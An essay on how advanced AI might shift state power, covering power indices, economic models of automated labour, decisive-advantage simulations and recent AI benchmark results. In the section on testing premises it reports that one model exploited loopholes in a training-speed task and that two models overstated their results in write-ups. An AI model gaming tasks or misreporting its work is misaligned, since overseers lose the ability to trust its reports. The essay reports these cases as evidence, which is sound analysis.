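# How advanced AI could change the sources of state power, and which states may gain first

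## What state power is and how it is measured

State power is a state's ability to get what it wants, abroad against other states and at home over its own population. It has come from people, money, weapons, energy and information, and from the government offices and armies that use them. The mix has changed before, as when steel became far more important to great powers between 1800 and 1900. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that gets machines to do tasks that otherwise take human thought, could change it again. Software that does most office and research work would make a country's output depend less on the size of its workforce. Better prediction would change what a government knows about its rivals, and automatic analysis of cameras, messages and bank records would change what it knows about its citizens. Which states would gain, and how soon, depends partly on what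 counts as power, and political scientists have never agreed on that.

### Resources and results

In a study of the balance of power, Lind (2024) notes that some scholars define power as the ability to produce desired outcomes, while others define it as a stock of capabilities. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, take the first view and call power "the relative capability of a state to achieve what it wants" in international affairs. But nobody can observe the outcome of a contest until it is over, so in practice analysts count power resources, which are the people, money, weapons, energy and information from which a state makes power. A state gets from resources to results through conversion, the work of turning a resource or a technical lead into something that another state, or the population, has to accept.

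Japan shows that a country's military power does not always grow with its wealth. In 1938 it had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its gross national product, yet it built a navy that challenged the Americans in wartime. (Daniels and Chang take the comparison from Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range assessment for decades.) By 1980 Japan's economy was well past the level typical of great powers, but by Lind's figures it spent 6 percent as much as the United States on its military and kept 12 percent as many people under arms. Japan was a great power when it was poorer, and not in 1980, because its government had chosen to turn less of its wealth into military force.

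Hans Morgenthau's *Politics Among Nations*, one of the founding works of international relations, lists nine elements of national power. Analysts can count five, at least roughly: population, geography, natural resources, industrial capacity and the readiness of the armed forces. The other four, national character, morale, and the quality of diplomacy and of government, are hard to count and have more to do with how a state converts its resources into power. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis and colleagues, 2000), a later study for the research organisation RAND, separates resources from their use explicitly. One chapter covers national resources (technology, enterprise, skilled people, capital and physical resources), and another covers national performance, which includes the outside constraints on a state and its ability to control its own society.

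Daniels and Chang doubt that a universal measure of power is possible, because power depends on the contest. An army that excels at high-intensity war may do badly against insurgents, and the American colonies beat the British Empire, the superpower of the day. Proposed measures have tended to perform poorly when analysts applied them beyond the cases they were designed for. This is a good reason to distrust rankings of states, but governments still have to judge their rivals. The two best-known simple measures give conflicting results for the two states that matter most for AI.

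### Two indices and their disagreement over China

The older one is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from an academic data project on the causes of war. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers every state from 1816 to 2022 and uses six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and the output of iron and steel. For each component, one works out a state's share of the world total in a given year. The index is the average of the six shares:

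$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{X_k}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the amount of component $k$ that state $i$ has, and $X_k$ is the total for all states. A state with a score of 1 would have all the world's people, soldiers, steel and energy use. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation of a software package for conflict research. Singer (1988), in *Reconstructing the Correlates of War Dataset on Material Capabilities of States, 1816–1985*, explains that the components were chosen to cover three dimensions, demographic, industrial and military. Half of the components (total population, urban population and military personnel) count people.

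CINC's main weakness is that it measures a country's scale but not its sophistication in skills, organisation and technology, as Lind points out. Its results since the arrival of computers have been odd. The Soviet Union overtook the United States on the index in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind technologically. China came near parity with the United States in the 1980s. In 2007 India ranked third in the world, far ahead of France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

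The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed a different approach. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross totals mislead because they leave out a country's liabilities, and that what counts is the net: what remains after a state has fed, policed and protected its people. A large population may produce vast output and also consume nearly all of it. Since nobody publishes a national balance sheet of that kind for two centuries of history, Beckley uses a stand-in. It multiplies gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) by GDP per head:

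$$\text{GDP}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}}=\frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

The formula is still in use. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies it to forecasts for 2035 in *Economic capability 2035* (2026), a small component of its power index.

The table gives Lind's figures for China in 2023 as a percentage of those for the United States, alongside figures for past great powers relative to the leading state of their time. GDP is adjusted for China's lower prices.

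| Measure | China, % of US | Median great power, % of leader | Middle half of great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 130 | 27 | 17–45 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 36 | 15 | 8–28 |
| Military spending | 32 | 48 | 23–105 |
| Military personnel | 153 | 175 | 88–267 |

The United States ranks first on Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, with a score almost three times China's. China's GDP is 1.30 times the American figure, but its GDP per head is only about 0.28 times the American figure, so its score is about 0.36 times the American score.

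CINC reverses the order and puts China ahead of the United States, as rounded shares show. The United States leads on only one of the six components, military spending. It accounts for about two-fifths of the world total and China spends 32 percent as much, so the American lead is some 27 percentage points. China makes more than half of the world's steel and the United States less than a twentieth, so the Chinese lead is at least 45 points. That lead alone exceeds the American lead in military spending, and China is also ahead on total population, urban population, energy use and soldiers, so its average across the six components is higher.

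The two measures disagree mainly because they treat population in opposite ways. A larger population directly raises a country's CINC score, while Beckley's formula divides by population, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with twice as many people gets half the score. CINC's use of steel as a sign of industrial strength widens the gap further.

That difference matters a lot for AI. A country that doubles its output by doubling its population at the same income doubles its score on Beckley's measure, while one that doubles what each person produces quadruples it. Software that adds output without adding people has the second effect, so an AI boom would raise the score sharply. CINC has no component for chips, software or data, so it would register the same boom only through the electricity it used and any steel and weapons it paid for. Beckley's measure has a weakness too. It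 uses GDP per head as a proxy for a skilled and well-organised society, and that proxy is less reliable when the income comes from machines or, as in some states already, from oil wells.

Lind tests which of these measures reproduce a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which historians largely agree. GDP does, and so does GDP times GDP per head. GDP per head alone fails, because many rich countries were never great powers and some great powers were fairly poor. Soviet GDP per head peaked at 37 percent of the leading state's, yet the country produced world-class nuclear and space technology. A national average doesn't show the best a country can do. China has hundreds of millions of poor people, but also some 50 million in Beijing and Shanghai who are much richer than the rest. This matters for a technology like AI, which a small number of specialists can advance.

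A state can be a great power while being much weaker than the leader. The median great power had only 15 percent of the leader's score on Beckley's measure, and the Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades with, at its peak, about 44 percent of American GDP. China's 36 percent on Beckley's measure therefore places it well within the great-power ranks, whichever country leads. If that pattern holds, a state would need an enormous AI lead to put a large rival out of the competition. It is less certain that the pattern will hold. Lind assumes that economic strength, whatever its source, will remain the foundation of power, and no state in the historical record could manufacture its workforce.

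### Power at home

None of these figures measures how well a government rules its own population. The usual term for this is state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, such as collecting taxes, counting the population, policing and providing services. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and put its decisions into practice.

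Rulers' power to act without others' consent and the state's capacity to administer its population vary independently. An absolute monarch could have a minister executed on a whim and still have little idea how many people lived in a distant province, let alone what they earned. The leaders of a modern democracy need the consent of courts, parliaments or voters for almost everything, but the state deducts income tax from wages every month and knows where nearly everyone lives. Feudal kingdoms were weak in both respects, while the one-party states of the twentieth century were strong in both.

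AI first affects infrastructural power, since it makes it easier to find, count and reach people. Despotic power may or may not then rise as well. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, an article on how later scholars have read the distinction between the two, warns that infrastructural power can become the vehicle for despotic ends, especially in wartime. It also says that the channels through which a state reaches firms and civic groups give those groups means to contest what it is doing. Part of that leverage comes from the state's need for cooperation. A government has to keep enough of its clerks, soldiers and taxpayers willing to cooperate, but it would depend on them less if it automated the work of clerks and soldiers. AI may therefore affect rule at home as much by replacing workers as by watching citizens.

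### How a major technology changes power

Daniels and Chang compare a major innovation to a change of climate, because it can turn a state's handicaps into advantages and its advantages into handicaps. In their account, it does this by adding new elements of power, changing the importance of old ones and altering what states try to get. They think this effect is larger than the one most writing on AI and national strength considers, which is how much faster or stronger the technology would make a country's existing forces and firms.

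Railways are their example of a new element of state power. Once armies and goods moved by rail, access to steel became part of a state's power. The same happened with oil after the internal combustion engine and with uranium after nuclear weapons. The gains from railways went disproportionately to countries that already had the ingredients for steel, though nobody had valued those deposits with railways in mind. For AI, they name four new elements that researchers often identify: data, AI scientists and engineers, compute (the processing power of the chips that train and run AI) and organisations able to adapt. Compute is the closest equivalent to steel. When they wrote, the technology for making the most advanced AI chips was concentrated in the United States and allied countries.

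Daniels and Chang give equal attention to organisations, and history supports this. A state can own the new resource and still fail to convert it into power. Many European armies failed to copy Napoleon's mass conscription even after watching it win, because it threatened the hierarchy of their officer corps. The US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to long-range missiles until President Eisenhower pressed it to change. Daniels and Chang add that medium-sized powers sometimes adapt faster than large ones in such periods, which is one reason not to predict the outcome solely from who has the most chips.

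The second effect is on what Daniels and Chang call the "coefficients" of power, or how much each source of power counts. Navies and then ballistic missiles reduced the protection that oceans and distance gave a country, although the geography stayed the same. Daniels and Chang expect that with AI, population will still matter but count for less, and scientists will count for more. They reason that machines will take over routine mental work as they earlier took over routine physical work, so an army will need fewer people to maintain equipment or study satellite images, and eventually fewer to fight. Defence planners might come to count autonomous systems and the domestic supply of AI chips as they once counted soldiers and men of military age. Ageing countries with low birth rates would benefit, if they have the technology.

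The argument about scientists resembles the one about steel. AI makes good researchers more productive, so it should most help countries that already have, or can attract, many of them. The leading example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins about as accurately as slow laboratory methods. This half of the forecast looks weaker than the half about population, because it assumes that AI will remain a tool for scientists, as steel remained a material for railway builders. If AI can do the research itself, a state can do without human scientists as well as other workers, and the advantage passes to whoever has the compute to run the largest number of artificial scientists.

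The third effect Daniels and Chang describe is that technology can change how states pursue security, wealth and prestige, even though these ultimate aims stay the same. Before the Industrial Revolution, productivity grew so slowly that conquering land was one of the main ways for a state to become richer. Industry gave states another way, and the value of conquest fell. Daniels and Chang worry that AI will create two new temptations. The first is to tighten control at home. Automated surveillance would cut the cost of watching each additional citizen, and governments whose institutions are still malleable might drift towards authoritarian rule because it had become easier to run. The second is to use AI to persuade foreign populations. China might conclude that investing heavily in AI propaganda was its best hope of absorbing Taiwan. Daniels and Chang offer these as early ideas, and the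 second in particular depends on AI persuasion working far better than they could show in 2021.

### Artificial general intelligence

How much AI changes state power depends on how much human work it can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, at human level or better. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, similarly defines it as systems that match or exceed humans "at most economically useful cognitive work". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes most physical labour. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote with the backing of some thirty governments, covers only cognitive tasks.

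Negele and colleagues sort the competing definitions into four milestones, which they think AI could plausibly pass in this order:

1. AI matches human experts at research on AI itself.
2. It matches them at the rest of science, apart from the physical handling of experiments.
3. It can do cognitive work in general, including jobs that rely on knowledge nobody has written down.
4. It can do all work, physical work included.

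The first two milestones would already put Daniels and Chang's forecast about scientists in doubt, but their forecast about population depends much more on the fourth. Much of what economies and states do requires physical work, such as pouring concrete, crewing ships, repairing power lines and staffing checkpoints. A country whose AGI could do only cognitive work could have an unlimited supply of planners and engineers and still run short of welders, so a rival with a large industrial workforce would keep much of its power. Once robots can do the physical jobs too, the rival loses that advantage, and rulers no longer need human soldiers and police. Negele and colleagues noted in late 2025 that progress on physical tasks was lagging behind progress on cognitive ones. If the lag persists, AI could transform research and office work years before armies and factories stop needing people, and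 the states that do well in that period might not be the ones that do well after it.

The case that AI will redistribute state power therefore rests on three changes, which need not happen together. Automated labour would change a state's resources and, with them, how much its government depends on its people. Better forecasting would mainly help with conversion, by letting a state better predict the results of its actions. Cheaper surveillance would affect infrastructural power at home. Automated labour has the largest potential effect of the three, and economists have worked out its consequences in the most detail.

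## Economic models of automated labour

A production function is a formula that gives a country's output from the capital and labour it uses. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study of whether an early lead in AGI could become permanent, starts from a standard one and adds a term for AI workers:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,[X(H+\eta A)]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as buildings and machines, $X$ is the general level of technology, $H$ is the number of human workers and $A$ is the number of AI workers. One AI worker can do the work of $\eta$ people, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The plus sign is the most important part of the equation because it makes AI workers perfect substitutes for human ones. A country can therefore add to its workforce by buying chips, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

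If the workforce grows tenfold and capital stays the same, output grows only about fivefold, because the exponent on labour is 0.7 and $10^{0.7}$ is about 5. If capital also grows tenfold, so does output.

### A small country with many chips

Suppose one country has 5 million workers and enough chips to run 200 million AI workers, each as good as a person. Another has 100 million workers and chips for only 10 million AI workers. In both, half of the people do cognitive work and half do physical work, and the economy needs both kinds. A simple way to write this is

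$$L = 2\sqrt{C\times P}$$

where $C$ and $P$ are the millions of workers, human or artificial, in cognitive and physical jobs. If each country builds enough capital to keep pace, its output is proportional to $L$, and one unit is what a million ordinary workers produce.

| | Small country, many chips | Large country, few chips |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 5 | 100 |
| AI does cognitive work | 63 | 110 |
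| AI does physical work too | 205 | 110 |

In the middle row, the small country gives all its office work to AI and moves its 5 million people into physical jobs. The large country divides its people so that it has 55 million workers of each kind. The small country's output rises from a twentieth of its rival's to more than half, but it has no one left to move into physical jobs. Another 100 million AI workers would add only 14 units to its output. The same 100 million would add about 100 units in the large country, which has people to do the physical work they plan. So as long as AI can do only cognitive work, extra chips are worth more in the country with more workers, and the small country might do best to rent its AI out.

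Once machines can also do physical work, the small country overtakes the large one and produces nearly twice as much, almost all of it with machines. Its government then depends far less on what its citizens earn. But the country needs close to 100 million robots, as well as the chips.

These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that plentiful cognitive labour can at least partly make up for scarce physical labour. If every welder needed exactly one planner and extra planners were useless, the small country would reach only 10 units in the middle row, against 110. The second is that capital keeps pace. If neither country built new factories, full automation would take the small one to about 67 units and the large one to 107, so the small country would still be behind.

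A very large AI workforce is more plausible than it may seem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at most nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide. This upper bound assumes that the agents run on cheap models, so each may not match a human worker. AI chips are also very unevenly distributed between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022.

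### How a lead could feed on itself

The two hypothetical countries would reinvest what they earn, and Sytsma models the effects of such reinvestment. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in resources that grows through economic feedback until rivals cannot catch up, but leaves open whether the leader would use those resources to coerce others.

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. They start level, except that the leader gets a head start of between three months and two years. Sytsma then tracks the gaps between them in technology ($\Delta x$), in how widely they use AI ($\Delta z$, the deployment gap) and in hardware ($\Delta h$). Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so zero is parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The technology gap changes at the rate

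$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta\bar z$$

The first term, $\phi$, is the head start, which fades. The last is learning from use, because an economy that runs more AI collects more data and experience, and its AI improves faster. Here $\Delta\bar z$ is the deployment gap, limited to what the leader's hardware can support. Most of what follows depends on the middle term. If $\lambda_x$ is negative, the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears every five years. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the gap grows on its own, because the leader's better AI is also better at improving AI. Sytsma uses this feedback loop to represent an intelligence explosion.

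The equation for deployment is

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z - \tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\ 0)$$

Better AI is worth using in more places, which is the term with $\rho$. The follower also adopts AI over time, so $\lambda_z$ is always negative. The last term is a brake that comes on when the leader wants to run more AI than its chips, data centres and power supply allow. Hardware itself depends on money:

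$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\Delta h$$

Here $\Delta y$ is the gap in income per head, and $\mu$ measures how strongly a richer economy outspends a poorer one on hardware. The terms $\xi$ and $\psi$ are again head starts. Income per head depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital. Sytsma runs the model both with investment that adjusts immediately and with investment that builds up slowly from savings. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence but cannot prevent it.

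With these equations a lead can grow even if technology leaks steadily to the follower. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

The left side represents a loop in which use improves AI and better AI gets more use. The right side is the product of two rates of catching up, which is positive because both rates are negative. Suppose that the technology and deployment gaps would each halve every three and a half years if left alone, which makes both rates about −0.2. The right side is then 0.04, and the lead grows if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are each just above 0.2.

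When hardware is scarce, the condition becomes

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

The leader's extra income now feeds the loop by buying hardware, which runs more AI, and experience with that AI improves it. If $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_h$ are both −0.15 and $\mu$ is 0.05 (roughly 5 percent of GDP spent on AI infrastructure each year), the lead grows once $\beta$ passes 0.3. A chip shortage can protect the leader in this model, because the richer side can buy its way out of the shortage first.

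### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew each one independently and uniformly at random from a wide range, then ran the model for 20 simulated years. The published counts imply about 4,000 runs, spread over four lengths of head start and the two speeds of investment.

| Head start | Runs that converge, % (fast / slow investment) | Runs that reach a hundredfold income gap, % (fast / slow) |
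|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 / 24 | 46 / 39 |
| 6 months | 20 / 22 | 53 / 45 |
| 12 months | 21 / 20 | 57 / 46 |
| 24 months | 22 / 20 | 62 / 58 |

A longer head start barely changes the share of runs in which the gap closes, since that depends on the feedback, but it does affect how far apart the two sides are after 20 years. A hundredfold gap means that the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades, which no country has come close to doing. In the remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, the gap is on a diverging path, but the leader is on average only 30 percent richer at the end, a lead few governments would call decisive.

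The gap is in income per head, so total output still depends on population. If a leader with 5 million people had a hundred times the income per head of a rival with 100 million, the rival would have 20 percent of the leader's total output. That is not far below the median for past great powers, which by Lind's figures was 27 percent of the leading state's GDP. If the two blocs had similar populations, a hundredfold gap would leave the follower with 1 percent, far below any state that has counted as a great power.

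Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive $\lambda_x$ and therefore an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through the loop of income and hardware. Only two reached it through learning from use alone, because a leader on that path usually runs short of hardware first.

Sytsma's headline shares depend heavily on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so drawing from it evenly gives about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs self-reinforcing progress from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of the other 1,500. These two figures are more useful than the headline shares because readers can weight them by their own odds of an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives an explosion one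 chance in ten should put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent. At even odds, it is about 42 percent.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that improvements in AI software have been doubling the effective value of a given amount of compute every six months. Automated research might make that about four times faster. Sytsma then assumes that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 0.53, which is rounded down to 0.50. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the figure would be about 0.1. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence behind the ranges for $\beta$ and $\rho$, both from 0 to 1.

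The equations are also linear, so an unstable gap grows without limit. Sytsma notes that if followers copied harder the further they fell behind, fewer gaps would start to grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. The model has no alliances, trade in goods or wars, and its AI always does what its operators want.

### Acting late

Sytsma also tests whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after falling well behind. In every run that had reached that gap, the follower now does nothing until the leader is five times richer, then adopts one of two policies for the rest of the 20 years. With denial, it tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of chips and infrastructure. With containment, it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy.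 The table shows the percentage of these runs in which each policy prevented the gap, at weak, medium and strong settings.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3 / 6 / 12 | 30 / 68 / 93 |
| Containment | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 10 / 15 / 19 |

If the lead comes from reinvested income, a determined follower can usually stop it even at a late stage. If it comes from an intelligence explosion, even strong denial succeeds only about a quarter of the time when it starts early, and much less often after that. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but this fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than the others, where strong denial works about equally well over a range of starting points.

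The bleak result for intelligence explosions is partly due to how mild the policies are. Even strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, in runs where it can be as high as 0.50, so in most runs the technology gap still reinforces itself. A policy that shut down the leader's research would have a larger effect. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out denial, since a poorer and less advanced state can cut off a leader's chips only if it or an ally controls something that the leader cannot make or buy elsewhere.

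### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, whose 2025 argument Sytsma cites, asks whether one country could produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anybody. It could not do so with ordinary growth, because if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson expects AGI that can do physical as well as cognitive work to change this. A country could then use its output to buy more automated workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise.

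Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating growth path, and the leader's economy starts 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, that puts the leader 14 years ahead. The lead stays at 14 years, but once both economies double every two years, it amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. Unlike Sytsma's leader, this one needs no advantage in technology, only its larger initial size.

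Trade complicates this because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would be the larger unit and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half. Britain's output grew about eightfold relative to the world's as it industrialised, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent of world output, or China two-thirds. The precedent is weak, though, because Britain took four centuries to go from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, on Davidson's figures, and never came near half. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so a bloc is the more plausible candidate.

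No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many places, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but doesn't think this would necessarily stop a determined leading country. If economies double every year or faster, that country would recover the loss quickly, and its threat to stop trading would give it a strong position in negotiations.

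Davidson takes copying more seriously. Followers can imitate what the leader had to invent, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built on American training techniques for its R1 model. Rivals can take apart any robot or phone they can buy. AI companies also have a strong incentive to sell abroad, because cognitive labour is worth most where there are workers and factories to use it, as in the invented example above. German workers might use American AI to convert existing factories to make robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax what they produce. To stop this, Washington would have to ban its own companies from making their most profitable sales and accept being poorer for a while.

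One reply to Davidson is that followers can copy only at their own speed. If research in the leading country runs a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere who take months to understand a new product will be copying something obsolete. Davidson partly accepts this. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But if software progress then slows while the build-up of robots and factories still has years to go, followers will get equally good AI in time to use it in their own build-up.

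The precedent a bloc sets could also stop it from forming. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who sees this coming may refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single government could keep its own regions from splitting off. Whoever is ahead might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

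Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the most likely version, an American-led bloc would extend today's restrictions on chip exports to shut out authoritarian states. Davidson therefore gives politics a much larger role than Sytsma, whose model uses a fixed number for how much of a lead survives copying. In Davidson's account, that amount depends largely on what governments allow their companies to sell.

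### How much growth to expect

Both arguments need growth far beyond anything on record, and economists disagree about whether AI will produce it. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, an earlier RAND study, compares two extremes for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", it can replace them, both in ordinary jobs and in research. If $L_H$ is the number of human workers, $L_{AI}$ the number of AI workers and $\omega$ the work of one AI worker relative to a person's, the two production functions are

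$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}[A\,L_H]^{1-\alpha}, \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}[A(L_H+\omega L_{AI})]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology. Research raises it, but raising it gets harder as knowledge accumulates. The number of AI workers depends on how much compute the economy buys and how many workers each unit of compute can run.

Without AI, the economy grows 1.8 percent a year. With AI as a tool, it grows 2.0 percent. With AI as a worker, the scenario called Agent World, it grows an average of 5.8 percent and is about 3.6 times as large in 2045 as the tool economy. A few runs with very high growth raise that average considerably. The median for Agent World is 4.6 percent a year, and 20 years at that rate instead of 2.0 percent makes an economy about 1.7 times as large. That would still be a historic change in the balance between two countries, but far smaller than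 a hundredfold gap.

The results depend most on how many AI workers a unit of compute can run, which Sytsma varies a thousandfold, but the share of GDP spent on compute also matters a great deal. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World does slightly worse than the tool economy because its AI workers are too few and not very capable. Economies in which AI agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers grow 25 or more percentage points a year faster than the tool economy by 2045, while those with a mixed workforce gain little. The study models a single economy with no rivals, so it estimates how large the gains could be but not which state would get them.

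The tool economy's extra 0.2 percentage points a year is close to the 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Sytsma reports as 0.10 to 0.16 points over a decade. Treating AI as something that makes certain tasks cheaper tends to produce numbers of this size. If AI cuts costs by a quarter on a twentieth of all the work in an economy, the total saving is a little over 1 percent. Gains that small would hardly affect the balance of power through the economy. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth much.

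*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its case for very fast progress on the growth of research effort. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require effort to roughly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level by the end of the decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. That would be more than enough, even allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work.

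One objection is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time, and that some work, such as drug trials, cannot be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that fields such as mathematics and computer science need few experiments, and that a huge supply of AI labour could design much better experiments and learn more from existing data. They also report a version of the calculation, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon find little useful to do. Ten million times the effort then gives only slightly more than the tenfold speed-up they are arguing for, and they concede that their case is no longer clear under that assumption.

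Writers on the other side see AI as a "normal technology", one that may matter as much as electricity but will spread about as slowly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from this camp, says that limited compute and the need for real-world data could slow progress even if AI systems become as good at research as humans. It adds that other bottlenecks may have gone unnoticed because they aren't what currently limits research.

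Much of this dispute is about whether plentiful AI labour can make up for whatever remains scarce. In the invented example, 200 million AI workers raised the small country's output from 5 units to 63 if cognitive labour could partly make up for a shortage of physical labour, but only to 10 if it could not. Fast-growth forecasts are closer to the first case, or assume that machines will soon remove the shortage, while low forecasts are closer to the second, or assume that AI will be able to do few jobs.

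### Testing the premises

Researchers can now measure how many jobs AI can do, at least for work on a computer. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gave a figure of 41.3 percent for the company's newest model in November 2026.

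Results for office work are similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI models do tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they use for people. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI had failed every task a senior researcher there gave it.

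These results make the scenario in the middle row of the invented example look much closer than it did a year ago. A system that fails on more than half of its projects still needs people to check its work and redo the failures, so it isn't yet the perfect substitute in Sytsma's equation. All of these tasks are done on a computer, so the scores don't indicate when machines will do the physical work that puts the small country ahead.

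The evidence on AI research, which matters most for $\lambda_x$, is more mixed. AI has taken over much of the engineering. In May 2026, Import AI reported that most people Clark meets at the leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI systems, and argued that this already automates a major part of AI research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from fairly vague instructions. In the same article, Anthropic puts the human share of decisions about the direction of its work in single digits, but says no AI can yet design its own successor without help.

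AI also does well on research problems with a clear score. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the training of a small image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the best previous solution, though it also exploited loopholes in the task.

Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI models to find a method that worked as well as a recent one devised by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The AI models had never seen the paper on the human method, and they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated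 their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew about that method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

One technique is limited evidence for a general conclusion, and AI models keep changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the AI evaluation organisation METR, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. For now, AI seems to speed up the parts of research that it can do and leave the rest at human speed, which limits the total gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes twice as fast. The upper end of Sytsma's range for $\lambda_x$ assumes that research goes four times as fast and that rivals cannot copy all of the extra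 progress.

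## Oil states as a comparison for governments that need fewer workers

Automated labour would also change how much a government needs its own people. This could happen without record growth, because that need depends more on who earns the country's income and who enforces its laws than on how fast the income rises.

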